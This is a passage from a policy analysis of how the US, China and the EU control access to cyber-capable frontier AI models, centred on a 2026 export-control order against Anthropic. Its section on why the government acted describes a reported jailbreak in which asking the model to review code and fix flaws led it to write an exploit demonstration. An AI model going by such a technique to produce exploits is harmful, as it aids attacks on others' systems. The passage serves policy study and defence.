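Conner accepts that the executive branch may need to stop a dangerous model, and thinks the action against Anthropic may even have been legitimate. He wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do this, subject to public disclosure and court review. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more favorable to the administration but reaches a similar position. It praises the benchmark as a stronger basis for review than Biden's order, and regrets that the administration ruled out the mandatory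 system that the benchmark could support.

### Bills in Congress and laws in the states

Several proposals would write federal oversight into law. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would assign it to a civilian-led body. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the act's sponsors, told Nolan that the work should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". An earlier bipartisan bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would require developers to submit advanced models to an Energy Department testing program before deploying them.

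In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a plan that calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes much further. It would outlaw AI far beyond human ability and systems that show listed warning signs, and would pause advanced development. These proposals mostly concern which models developers may build or release, and would largely leave developers to decide which customers may use a released model.

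State laws also let developers decide who may use their models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including certain cyberattacks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Before deploying a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes any general restrictions on its use. A developer could therefore comply with strict vetting of users or none, as long as it described its policy accurately.

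New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. The legislature's original text would also have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments negotiated by Governor Kathy Hochul removed that ban. The ban would have applied to the release of a model, without distinguishing between its users.

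OpenAI has proposed that Congress combine the California and New York laws and a similar Illinois bill, SB 315, into a single federal law that overrides state law (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). The proposal would also strengthen CAISI as the government's main tester of frontier models. Developers would have one set of public duties instead of several, but a federal law copied from the state ones would still not govern how officials select the first users of a covered model.

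## Restrictions by nationality and at the border

Export controls normally restrict what leaves a country, but American law can also treat showing technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. This lets officials restrict who uses a model within the country. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used this power to restrict access to Anthropic's two strongest models, and the company took them offline for everyone, including Americans. China published draft controls on AI hacking technology in October, but they would apply only when the technology goes abroad.

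### Deemed exports

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, regulates technology as well as goods. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, make or use a product, such as a design or a manufacturing method. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, a section of the Export Administration Regulations, a company that releases technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States has exported it to that person's country (lawyers call this a deemed export).

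Suppose Ostrel, the imaginary developer, has an office in Boston, and an engineer from India works there on a temporary visa. A colleague shows her the source code of a controlled program and explains it. The law treats this as an export to India, called a deemed export, even though the code never left the building. If sending the code to India requires a license, Ostrel needed one before the colleague showed it to her. Boston College's guide to export terms, *Key Definitions*, lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits among the ways a deemed export can happen.

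The rule goes by the engineer's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, regardless of how trustworthy she is. Someone who was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian. The University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* adds that the rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States or to people with protected status, such as refugees. Ostrel can therefore show the engineer in Boston the code once she becomes a permanent resident.

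Deemed exports do not include object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* also excludes published information and software, and this exclusion probably covers the weights of a model that anyone can download.

In January 2025 the Biden administration added an export control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said would have "stifled American innovation" (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, 2026). Export controls on AI then again applied almost entirely to chips.

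### A license requirement by letter

BIS usually changes export controls by publishing a rule. It can also inform a single company by private letter that a particular export now needs a license. These "is informed" letters take effect at once, without the public comment period that normally precedes a new rule (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). BIS sent some to the chipmaker Nvidia in 2025 about products bound for China, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The letters usually concern specific customers and often come before broader public restrictions, according to Just Security.

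BIS can send a letter with little consultation. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that these letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications (S&P Global, 2026). This makes the letters useful in an emergency but removes a check on mistakes.

### The June 12 order

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, to selected defenders. On June 12, the company received an "is informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, reports that the letter required Anthropic to obtain a license before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access to it anywhere in the world, including the company's own foreign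 employees in the United States.

The letter relied on two powers. One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a license when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the use of the second power odd, because the order covered foreigners from every country, including civilians, and did not explain what military-intelligence use the models would serve.

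Anthropic could legally have continued to serve Americans in the United States, but it could not tell which users they were. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A payment card or an internet address gives a rough idea of where someone is but does not establish their nationality, and a single business account might have users from a dozen countries. Guessing would have been risky because violations can bring criminal and civil penalties, as HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that day and left its other models running.

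A deemed export rule is manageable for a laboratory with ten engineers it knows well, but it can effectively shut down a public service with hundreds of millions of users unless the company has already verified their nationalities.

### Why the government acted

The letter gave no details of the security concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic said it understood that officials had heard of a way to jailbreak Fable. The technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws, which is the kind of request developers make every day.

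Anthropic later identified the source as a report by researchers at Amazon, one of its investors. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 identified the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

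Officials and their allies described the danger as far more serious. Rozenshtein quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who said a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused. Kessler told the House committee that the government had based the order on its own evaluation of the risks and that it "wasn't based on a phone call". He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House.

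Anthropic had an interest in making the jailbreak look minor, but it named the models it had tested, and neither Sacks nor Kessler offered comparable technical detail. On the available evidence, the technique gave an attacker little new. Officials could still reasonably have worried that someone would soon find a broader jailbreak, since only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic also expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. It replied that if recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak became the industry standard, this would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers".

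It is also doubtful that foreigners were the real target. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted to stop everyone from using Fable and chose export law knowing that Anthropic would have to shut it down. Officials' remarks to Axios, quoted in the article, support the first claim. One official said that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses. That reason for delay has little to do with users' nationality. It is harder to establish whether officials knew in advance that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality.

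### Partial permission and restoration

In a second letter, sent on June 26, Lutnick found that safeguards were adequate for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*). The letter removed the license requirement for a list of organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. An Indian engineer at a power company on the list, for example, could use the model because the permission depended on her employer.

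The letter did not mention Fable 5, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. This makes sense if the worry was a jailbreak, since the people on the Mythos list were already supposed to have its full abilities, while Fable was open to anyone. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Anthropic described the letter as notice that it could redeploy Mythos to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. An export control alone would not have stopped an American utility with only American staff from using the model, so by this point both sides seem to have treated the order as a control on domestic use too.

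Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the department's letter, which said Anthropic no longer needed a license for either model, "including deemed export or deemed reexport". Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", a remark also quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on July 1.

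Anthropic made two kinds of concession. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. It also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official tests.

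Anthropic began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale for jailbreaks. The proposal would score a technique on four points: how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many attack tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily people can find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first point. No such scale existed in June, so other developers could not tell how bad a jailbreak had to be before Commerce would act.

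Not all foreign users of Mythos regained access immediately when the license requirement ended. Anthropic wrote on June 30 that it was still coordinating with the government on access for its wider group of domestic and international partners. The order no longer barred a foreign bank in Project Glasswing from using the model, but the bank still had to wait for a decision involving American officials.

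The threat also remained after the order ended. In July, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward for its voluntary review. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not take part. This is better evidence for the charge of de facto licensing than the timing of OpenAI's decision to limit GPT-5.6, because the official in charge of export controls himself linked the voluntary review to the power to restrict models.

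### Whether using a model is an export

The order was based on the assumption that a foreigner who sends a prompt to a model and gets a reply has received an export. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS had taken a different view of similar services. Under those opinions, using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill suggests that BIS did not clearly have that power already.

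The Harvard Law Review essay compares access to a model with access to object code. The regulations do not count giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, and a Fable customer sees only the model's answers, never its weights or source code. Commerce could reply that access still gives away the technology, because a rival can train its own model on huge numbers of those answers, a method called distillation. But a skilled engineer can also reconstruct much of a program's source code from its object code, and the regulations allow that risk. This is a good objection to the order, though a weaker one if distilling a model proves much easier than reconstructing a program.

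Rozenshtein suggests that Commerce could instead treat an answer as controlled technology if it contains information needed to build or use a controlled hacking tool. This could justify blocking an exploit but not a recipe, and the letter did not distinguish between the two.

The order's legal basis is firmest for Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the model weights, since the weights are the technology itself. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) warn in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that such a ban bars most engineers at American laboratories from their employers' best models, because up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories were born abroad. That figure overstates the effect, since many of these people are citizens or permanent residents, to whom the rule does not apply. Excluding the rest could still remove some of the researchers best able to fix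 a jailbreak.

Four members of the House, two from each party, also questioned the procedure. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice steps that come with its power over emerging technologies. They also asked whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability. If they did, a foreign attacker whom the order barred from Fable could have used one of those instead.

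### China's Announcement No. 48

China's commerce ministry discussed export controls with AI and chip companies in the summer, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). The proposals could have limited foreign access to model weights, training data and chip designs, and restricted overseas production of Chinese-designed chips, according to Entrepreneur Asia Pacific's *China Weighs Export Curbs on Advanced AI Models and Chip Designs*.

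On October 16, China's Ministry of Commerce and its science ministry jointly published *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a draft known in English as Announcement No. 48. It would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of those that companies may not export or may export only with a license. AI accounts for 23 of them, solar power for 12 and biomedicine for five.

Two of the AI entries concern hacking directly. In *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), a set of official answers carried by the financial news site JRJ, a ministry spokesperson explains that China would ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code. Mutating malware means rewriting it so that it looks different but does the same damage, which helps it get past security software. Exporting technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery would require a license. The stricter treatment of malicious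 code is reasonable because defenders have much more use for a tool that finds flaws than for one that disguises malware.

The ministry says the malicious code technology could help someone attack critical infrastructure, the defense industry or core government systems, and would endanger everyone if terrorists or criminals got it. It says the draft targets no particular country. Most of the 40 entries include specific technical thresholds, and the ministry expects companies to remain free to export most AI technology.

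The draft covers large models more generally, and its requirements depend on how the model is delivered. Suppose a company in Hangzhou wants to supply a large model on the restricted list to a bank in Singapore. If the bank installs a copy on its own servers, the company needs a license, because the technology has moved abroad. If the company runs the copy on its own cloud in Singapore, it may qualify for an automatic license, since it keeps control. If the model stays in Hangzhou and the bank uses it through an API, a website or an app, the export rule does not apply.

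The ministry's answer concerned restricted large models. It did not say whether a company could sell foreigners remote use of a system in the banned category, such as one built to write malware, although China's criminal law on hacking tools might prohibit such a sale anyway. China's 2021 rules on software flaws could also restrict an API service that the export rule does not, since the company could not tell the bank about an undisclosed flaw in someone else's product.

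The draft does not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. A company that wants to open-source restricted AI technology for the first time would get an automatic license or similar treatment, with almost no delay. This leaves a large gap, because people abroad could then download the weights of a flaw-finding model, even though selling the same model privately to a single foreign bank would require a full license. The ministry presents the exception as support for open-source AI. It promises the same easy treatment to companies that have chips made abroad, so on that point the October draft looks milder than the proposals reported in July.

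Since the day of the announcement, companies have had to register with the ministry before exporting any listed technology. Those that had already begun an export must register too. The duty covers transfers of ownership to someone abroad, licenses for use abroad, and cases where a foreign party takes over the owner of technology in China. The company must identify both parties and report the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected price. The announcement mentions no approval step at this stage, so the ministry mainly learns who is selling what. Companies must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. Comments on the draft closed on November 15, and the duty lasts until a revised catalogue takes effect.

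### Who each control reaches

The American order and the Chinese draft use similar language about national security but affect different people:

| Situation | US order of June 12 | Chinese draft of October 16 |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign engineer works with the model at the developer's home office | License needed | Not covered |
| A foreign customer uses the model over the internet | License needed | Not covered, for restricted large models |
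| A foreign customer installs a copy abroad | License needed | License needed if restricted, barred if prohibited |
| A citizen uses the model at home | No license needed, but Anthropic cut off access | Not covered |

China could write a nationality rule under its 2020 Export Control Law, which covers Chinese people and organizations that supply controlled items to foreigners. This resembles a deemed export. The October draft is instead based on China's foreign trade law, and the ministry asks whether restricted technology leaves China.

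The treatment of API access suggests that the two governments had different worries. A foreign attacker can use a strong model's abilities over the internet wherever its weights are stored, so a government mainly afraid of attacks would want to control API access. The Chinese draft does not restrict that access and focuses on copies of models. This does more to keep valuable know-how in China than to keep hacking ability from foreigners, although a provider can monitor API users and cut them off.

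### Barriers set by companies

AI companies restrict users by nationality without being ordered to. OpenAI has blocked API traffic from China since 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on Chinese customers to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by Chinese firms. A software company in Singapore with a Chinese parent therefore cannot buy access, even if none of its staff is Chinese. Anthropic looks at ownership because a Chinese parent could pass the technology on, either by choice or because Chinese authorities compel it to. The ownership test does not bar a Chinese citizen who works for a Canadian bank.

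Chinese companies also restrict access. Alibaba has banned its staff from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so employees who got around Anthropic's restrictions would still be breaking company rules. MiniMax limits the fuller version of M4 to research institutions in China.

### Older controls on intrusion software

Governments had export controls on hacking tools long before chatbots. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 countries coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. The United States and nearly all EU members belong to it, but China does not. In 2013 the members added to their control list systems specially designed to create, deliver or control "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defenses to take data or run an attacker's instructions. Security researchers objected that this could stop them from warning foreign colleagues about flaws,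 and in 2017 the members exempted disclosing flaws and responding to attacks.

The Wassenaar Arrangement is not legally binding, so each member writes the controls into its own law. The US controls took effect in 2022 and include an exception that lets companies send most of these tools to most countries without a license, with tighter limits for government customers in countries such as China and Russia. The EU applies the controls through Regulation 2021/821, under which companies apply to their national authority for permission to export listed tools outside the EU.

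These controls probably do not cover a general-purpose model such as GPT-6.2 Astra, because it was not specially designed for intrusion. The argument for covering a model is stronger if its developer trained it to write and deliver exploits. But the drafters had spyware and attack consoles in mind, and the wording fits a trained model badly. Both the American and the EU rules also exclude software that is already public, so they would do little to restrict open-weight models.

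The EU regulation applies to electronic transfers as well as physical ones, so emailing a listed tool from Paris to Delhi can require an export authorization. But the regulation has no general equivalent of the American deemed export rule. If Ostrel had an office in Paris, the engineer from India could normally work with the tool there without an authorization.

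## The European Union: duties on the developer

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, makes the provider of a very capable general-purpose model responsible for keeping the model's risks acceptable. EU law has no list of who may use a model that can break into networks, and no official test for approving users. The provider may vet users, or it may open the model to everyone and rely on filters.

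### Which models the Act covers

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that arises from the abilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market. *Article 51* of the European Commission's consolidated text puts a model in this class if technical tests show "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its abilities or impact are equivalent.

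The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the Act's threshold.

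A model far below the threshold can still find security flaws when it runs inside the right software, as in Riegler and colleagues' pipeline. The Commission can designate a smaller model only if it is general-purpose, so a narrow tool that only inspects code might fall outside these rules.

The presumption can also cover too many models. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that, under Article 52, a provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. In a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years. Article 51 lets the Commission change the threshold or add benchmarks. A benchmark for offensive cyber capability would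 bring the European trigger closer to the American one.

The rules apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) pointed this out to American companies two years before the Commission could enforce the rules. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

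"Placing on the market" means supplying a model for the first time in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays. Offering a model to thirty selected firms would probably count if one of them is in the EU, whereas China's registration rules apply only to services for the public. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, even internal use can count if it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. But a developer that supplies nobody in Europe avoids most of the duties, so strict rules can leave European defenders without the best tools.

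Under *Article 53*, in the European Commission's text, open-source developers are exempt from preparing technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on their models. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so the EU rules apply to powerful open-weight models, which the American review framework leaves out.

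### What the provider has to do

*Article 55*, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, gives providers of these models four duties. They must test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, and assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattacks. The article does not mention vetting users, so any access restriction has to follow from the duty to mitigate systemic risks.

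These duties have applied since August 2, 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission could not demand information, get access to models or recall them until a year later. According to the European Commission, models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Claude Mythos and the two Astra models came out in 2026, so the later deadline does not apply to them.

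The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 27, 2026, appears to have left the duties intact. The Commission's consolidated text labels passages that the Omnibus added or amended, and Articles 51, 53 and 93 carry no such labels. The Commission's summary of its original proposal also lists no cut to Article 55. That proposal mainly delayed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, and simplified paperwork for smaller companies. It would also have put the AI Office in charge of many AI systems built on general-purpose models.

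### The Code of Practice

Article 55 doesn't explain how much risk is acceptable or how to measure it. Providers can rely on a voluntary code, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. In its safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, name four systemic risks that every signatory must examine:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
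- loss of human control over a model
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation of people's behaviour or beliefs

The European code defines cyber offence as "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical infrastructure. A model can create this risk by making attacks much easier for beginners or by helping experts do much more damage, for example by finding flaws automatically or generating exploits. China's registration test has no category for cyber offence. The policy that DeepSeek published in December covers nearly the same four risks as the European code and also calls them "systemic". DeepSeek has not signed the code, but the resemblance suggests that its staff had read it.

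For each named risk, a signatory defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. It then tests the model, estimates the likelihood and severity of harm, and decides whether the risk, with a safety margin added, is acceptable. If the risk is too high, the signatory must reduce it and repeat the assessment before proceeding. It may have to withhold the model, restrict its supply or recall it.

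The signatory sets the tiers and makes the decision itself. Samwald and colleagues give eight examples of safety measures, including filtering the training data and teaching the model to refuse requests. Another is staging access, for instance by "limiting API access to vetted users" or by not publishing the weights at first. Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos fits this example well. But the code doesn't require vetting, and it has no criteria for who should pass. A company could comply whether it admitted every European hospital or none, as long as it had good reasons to think the remaining risk was acceptable.

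The code indirectly limits the choice by requiring safeguards that can withstand attempts to remove them, given how the company distributes the model. It is much harder to show that safeguards meet this requirement when anyone can download and retrain the model.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI among the code's signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Kroet (2025) reports that Meta refused to sign because it thought the code restricted innovation. TechInformed noted that no Chinese company had signed in the first round, and none of the major Chinese developers is on the Commission's later list. A company that refuses to sign is still bound by the AI Act and has to convince the Commission that it complies by other means.

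Signatories must also tell the AI Office whether and how governments influence their decisions to release a model. OpenAI's filings should therefore describe the American review whose rules the US government refuses to publish. However, the code allows redactions in reports on individual models where national security law requires them.

### From training run to recall

Suppose Ostrel, the imaginary developer, is an American company that has signed the code and plans to launch a model in Europe on June 1. In January it realizes that the training run will pass 10²⁵ operations. Under Article 52, it must notify the Commission within two weeks. It does so on January 20, and the code then requires it to settle its safety framework by February 17. It must send the AI Office a full copy within five business days of settling the framework.

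Ostrel has defined three tiers for cyber offence. A model in the lowest tier can exploit publicly known flaws, one in the middle tier can take over a small, weakly defended network, and one in the top tier can take over a hardened network. Testers inside and outside the company spend 20 business days testing a version of its model with as few safeguards as possible, and find that it reaches the middle tier.

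Ostrel decides that the risk is too high to release the model publicly without safeguards. It tries a filter, but the testers get around it within a week. It then concludes that offering the model only to 40 vetted organizations would bring the risk within its own limit. On June 1 it launches the restricted version and sends the AI Office a report justifying the decision.

At this point no European authority has approved the model. Ostrel does not have to wait for a reply to its report, and the code does not require it to name the 40 organizations. A Chinese company, by contrast, needs an accepted filing before it can open a chatbot to the public.

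In July a thief takes over an account at one of the 40 organizations and uses the model to shut down a regional power grid. Ostrel must send an initial report within two days of learning that its model was involved. The deadline for other serious cybersecurity breaches is five days, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the code.

The AI Office can now demand documents under Article 91. Under Article 92 it can evaluate the model and require Ostrel to provide access through an API or other technical means. It can use outside experts for the evaluation. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes draft rules on how the Commission would choose these experts and protect companies' rights before imposing fines.

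In the European Commission's text, *Article 93* allows the Commission to ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, "where necessary and appropriate". Oddly, the Commission can request new safeguards only after an Article 92 evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, but a request to withdraw the model has no such condition. The Commission could arguably take the more drastic step with less preparation, though a court would probably expect it to show why a milder measure was not enough.

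If Ostrel ignores the request, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. With a turnover of €2 billion, Ostrel could have to pay up to €60 million.

The AI Office may prefer to start with a "structured dialogue", in which Ostrel might offer to cut the list to 15 power and water companies whose staff log in with physical security keys. The Commission could then make that offer binding. This is the closest the AI Act comes to an official decision on who may use a particular model, though the company proposes the terms.

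It is unclear whether the AI Office can judge such an offer. The experts who drafted the safety chapter wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, proposes an office that can test attack skills itself instead of depending on developers' own reports.

### How ENISA got access to Mythos

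When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, all twelve named partners were based in the United States. The Commission asked Anthropic to give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access so that it could test the model.

The talks took five months, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic agreed in principle in June, but Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that ENISA did not get access for another three months. CEPS had already counted ENISA among Glasswing's members in mid-June, probably on the basis of the agreement in principle.

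On September 10 the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the agency had earlier received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that Anthropic's selected partners had by that date been using Mythos 5 for three months.

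Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic and did not say why there had been a delay. The June 12 export-control order and Anthropic's later talks with US officials about foreign partners probably explain part of the delay.

ENISA was also behind again when it gained access, because it still could not use Mythos 5.1. Unless Anthropic has extended the agency's access since September, ENISA is now two releases behind the current version, 5.2.

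The Commission negotiated because for most of this period it had no power to require access. Its enforcement powers began on August 2, about five weeks before ENISA got access. They may have helped it negotiate at the end, but no public evidence shows that they did. Article 92 would still have been an awkward basis for demanding access. It lets the AI Office examine a model to check compliance or investigate systemic risk, but does not entitle ENISA to use the model to look for flaws in European networks.

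CEPS complained in June that a Europe that must ask permission to see a threat to its own infrastructure is "queuing" for the technology instead of shaping it. That is now less true of the AI Office, which can demand access to a model sold in Europe. But ENISA and every European company that wants such a model for defence still apply to the same American schemes as everyone else.

### What the member states can do

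The European Commission has exclusive power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it acts through the AI Office (Springlex, *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*). National governments cannot enforce these rules themselves, but a national market surveillance authority can ask the Commission to use its powers. Germany's new AI security institute may give Germany its own expertise on dangerous models, but the Act does not let the German government order their withdrawal from the market.

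Criminal law is mostly national, within limits set by EU directives. Article 7 of Directive 2013/40/EU, on attacks against information systems, requires member states to punish people who make, sell or distribute passwords or similar codes that open a system, or programs "designed or adapted primarily" for committing offences such as illegal access. The maximum sentence must be at least two years in prison, except in minor cases. Denmark has an opt-out from the directive.

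Suppliers commit the offence only if they also act without right and intend someone to use the tool for a crime. The drafters added the intent requirement to protect people who make tools for testing security. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took a similar view of an older national offence in 2009, finding that it did not cover dual-use security software merely because criminals could also use it.

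Someone who retrains an open-weight model on exploits and advertises it on a criminal forum as a break-in tool could well be guilty. Ostrel would not be guilty merely because one of its vetted customers turned out to be a thief. A developer that published a general-purpose model knowing that some people would misuse it would not be guilty either, since knowing this is not the same as intending it. China's equivalent offence is broader, because supplying a tool "specially used" for intrusion can be a crime without proof that the supplier wanted anyone to commit a crime with it.

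The EU treaties also make national security the sole responsibility of member states. The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The French intelligence services could therefore run an attack model without EU approval. France could probably also bar certain users on its territory from a particular model if it had a convincing security reason, although a broad ban on a product sold across the EU would invite a legal challenge. A European equivalent of the June 12 order is therefore more likely to come from a national government than from the Commission.

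### Does Europe restrict less because it has few such models?

One explanation for why the EU has no rules on users is that Europe has little to restrict. CEPS describes Europe as a consumer of frontier AI with little influence over it, and the models that broke into AISI's ranges all came from American companies. On this view, Brussels would write stricter rules about users if a European company had built Mythos.

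The AI Act places the same duties on developers wherever they are based, except that those outside the EU must appoint a representative. Mistral, a Paris company that publishes the weights of many of its models, has the same duties under Article 55 as OpenAI if it trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, and its open licences do not exempt it. Both companies have signed the same code of practice.

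The law's history suggests the opposite. In November 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for the models underlying AI products and proposed codes of conduct instead, because they worried about holding back European developers. The best known of these were Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha. But the three governments were concerned with economic competition, and models could not yet carry out whole attacks. A government might react differently to a domestic model that could break into its own ministries' computer systems.

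The limits of the EU's powers better explain why the law puts duties on developers. The AI Act is largely a product safety law for the single market, and such laws usually put duties on whoever makes or sells the product. Deciding which citizens or foreigners may handle a dangerous technology is closer to national security, which the member states have kept for themselves. Hosting more frontier developers would not change that division of powers.

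The explanation works better for what governments do informally than for the text of the law. American officials could ask OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners and expect it to agree, because the company is based in their country and depends on their goodwill. The Commission had to negotiate for months to get one agency access to Mythos. If Mistral trained a model that strong, the French government could make a similar informal request, backed by national security powers. No Mistral model is known to have reached that level, so this part of the claim is plausible but untested.

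The EU's duties on developers are binding, while the main American review is officially voluntary, so it is also misleading to describe Europe simply as restricting less. And a security engineer in Lyon faces at least as many barriers to Mythos as one in Ohio, although an American company and the American government set those barriers.

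## Whether restricting access keeps the capability from attackers

Restricting access to a model keeps offensive capability from attackers only while they have no close substitute. A criminal whom Anthropic turns away loses little if he can download an equally good model. *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, Ferren's commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, lists other routes: jailbreaking a public model, getting illicit access to a restricted one, or building one's own. It reports that outsiders had reportedly used restricted American models by June 2026.

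### What a delay is worth

If attackers will eventually get a substitute, restricting access mainly delays them, and the value of that delay depends on how many flaws defenders fix in the meantime.

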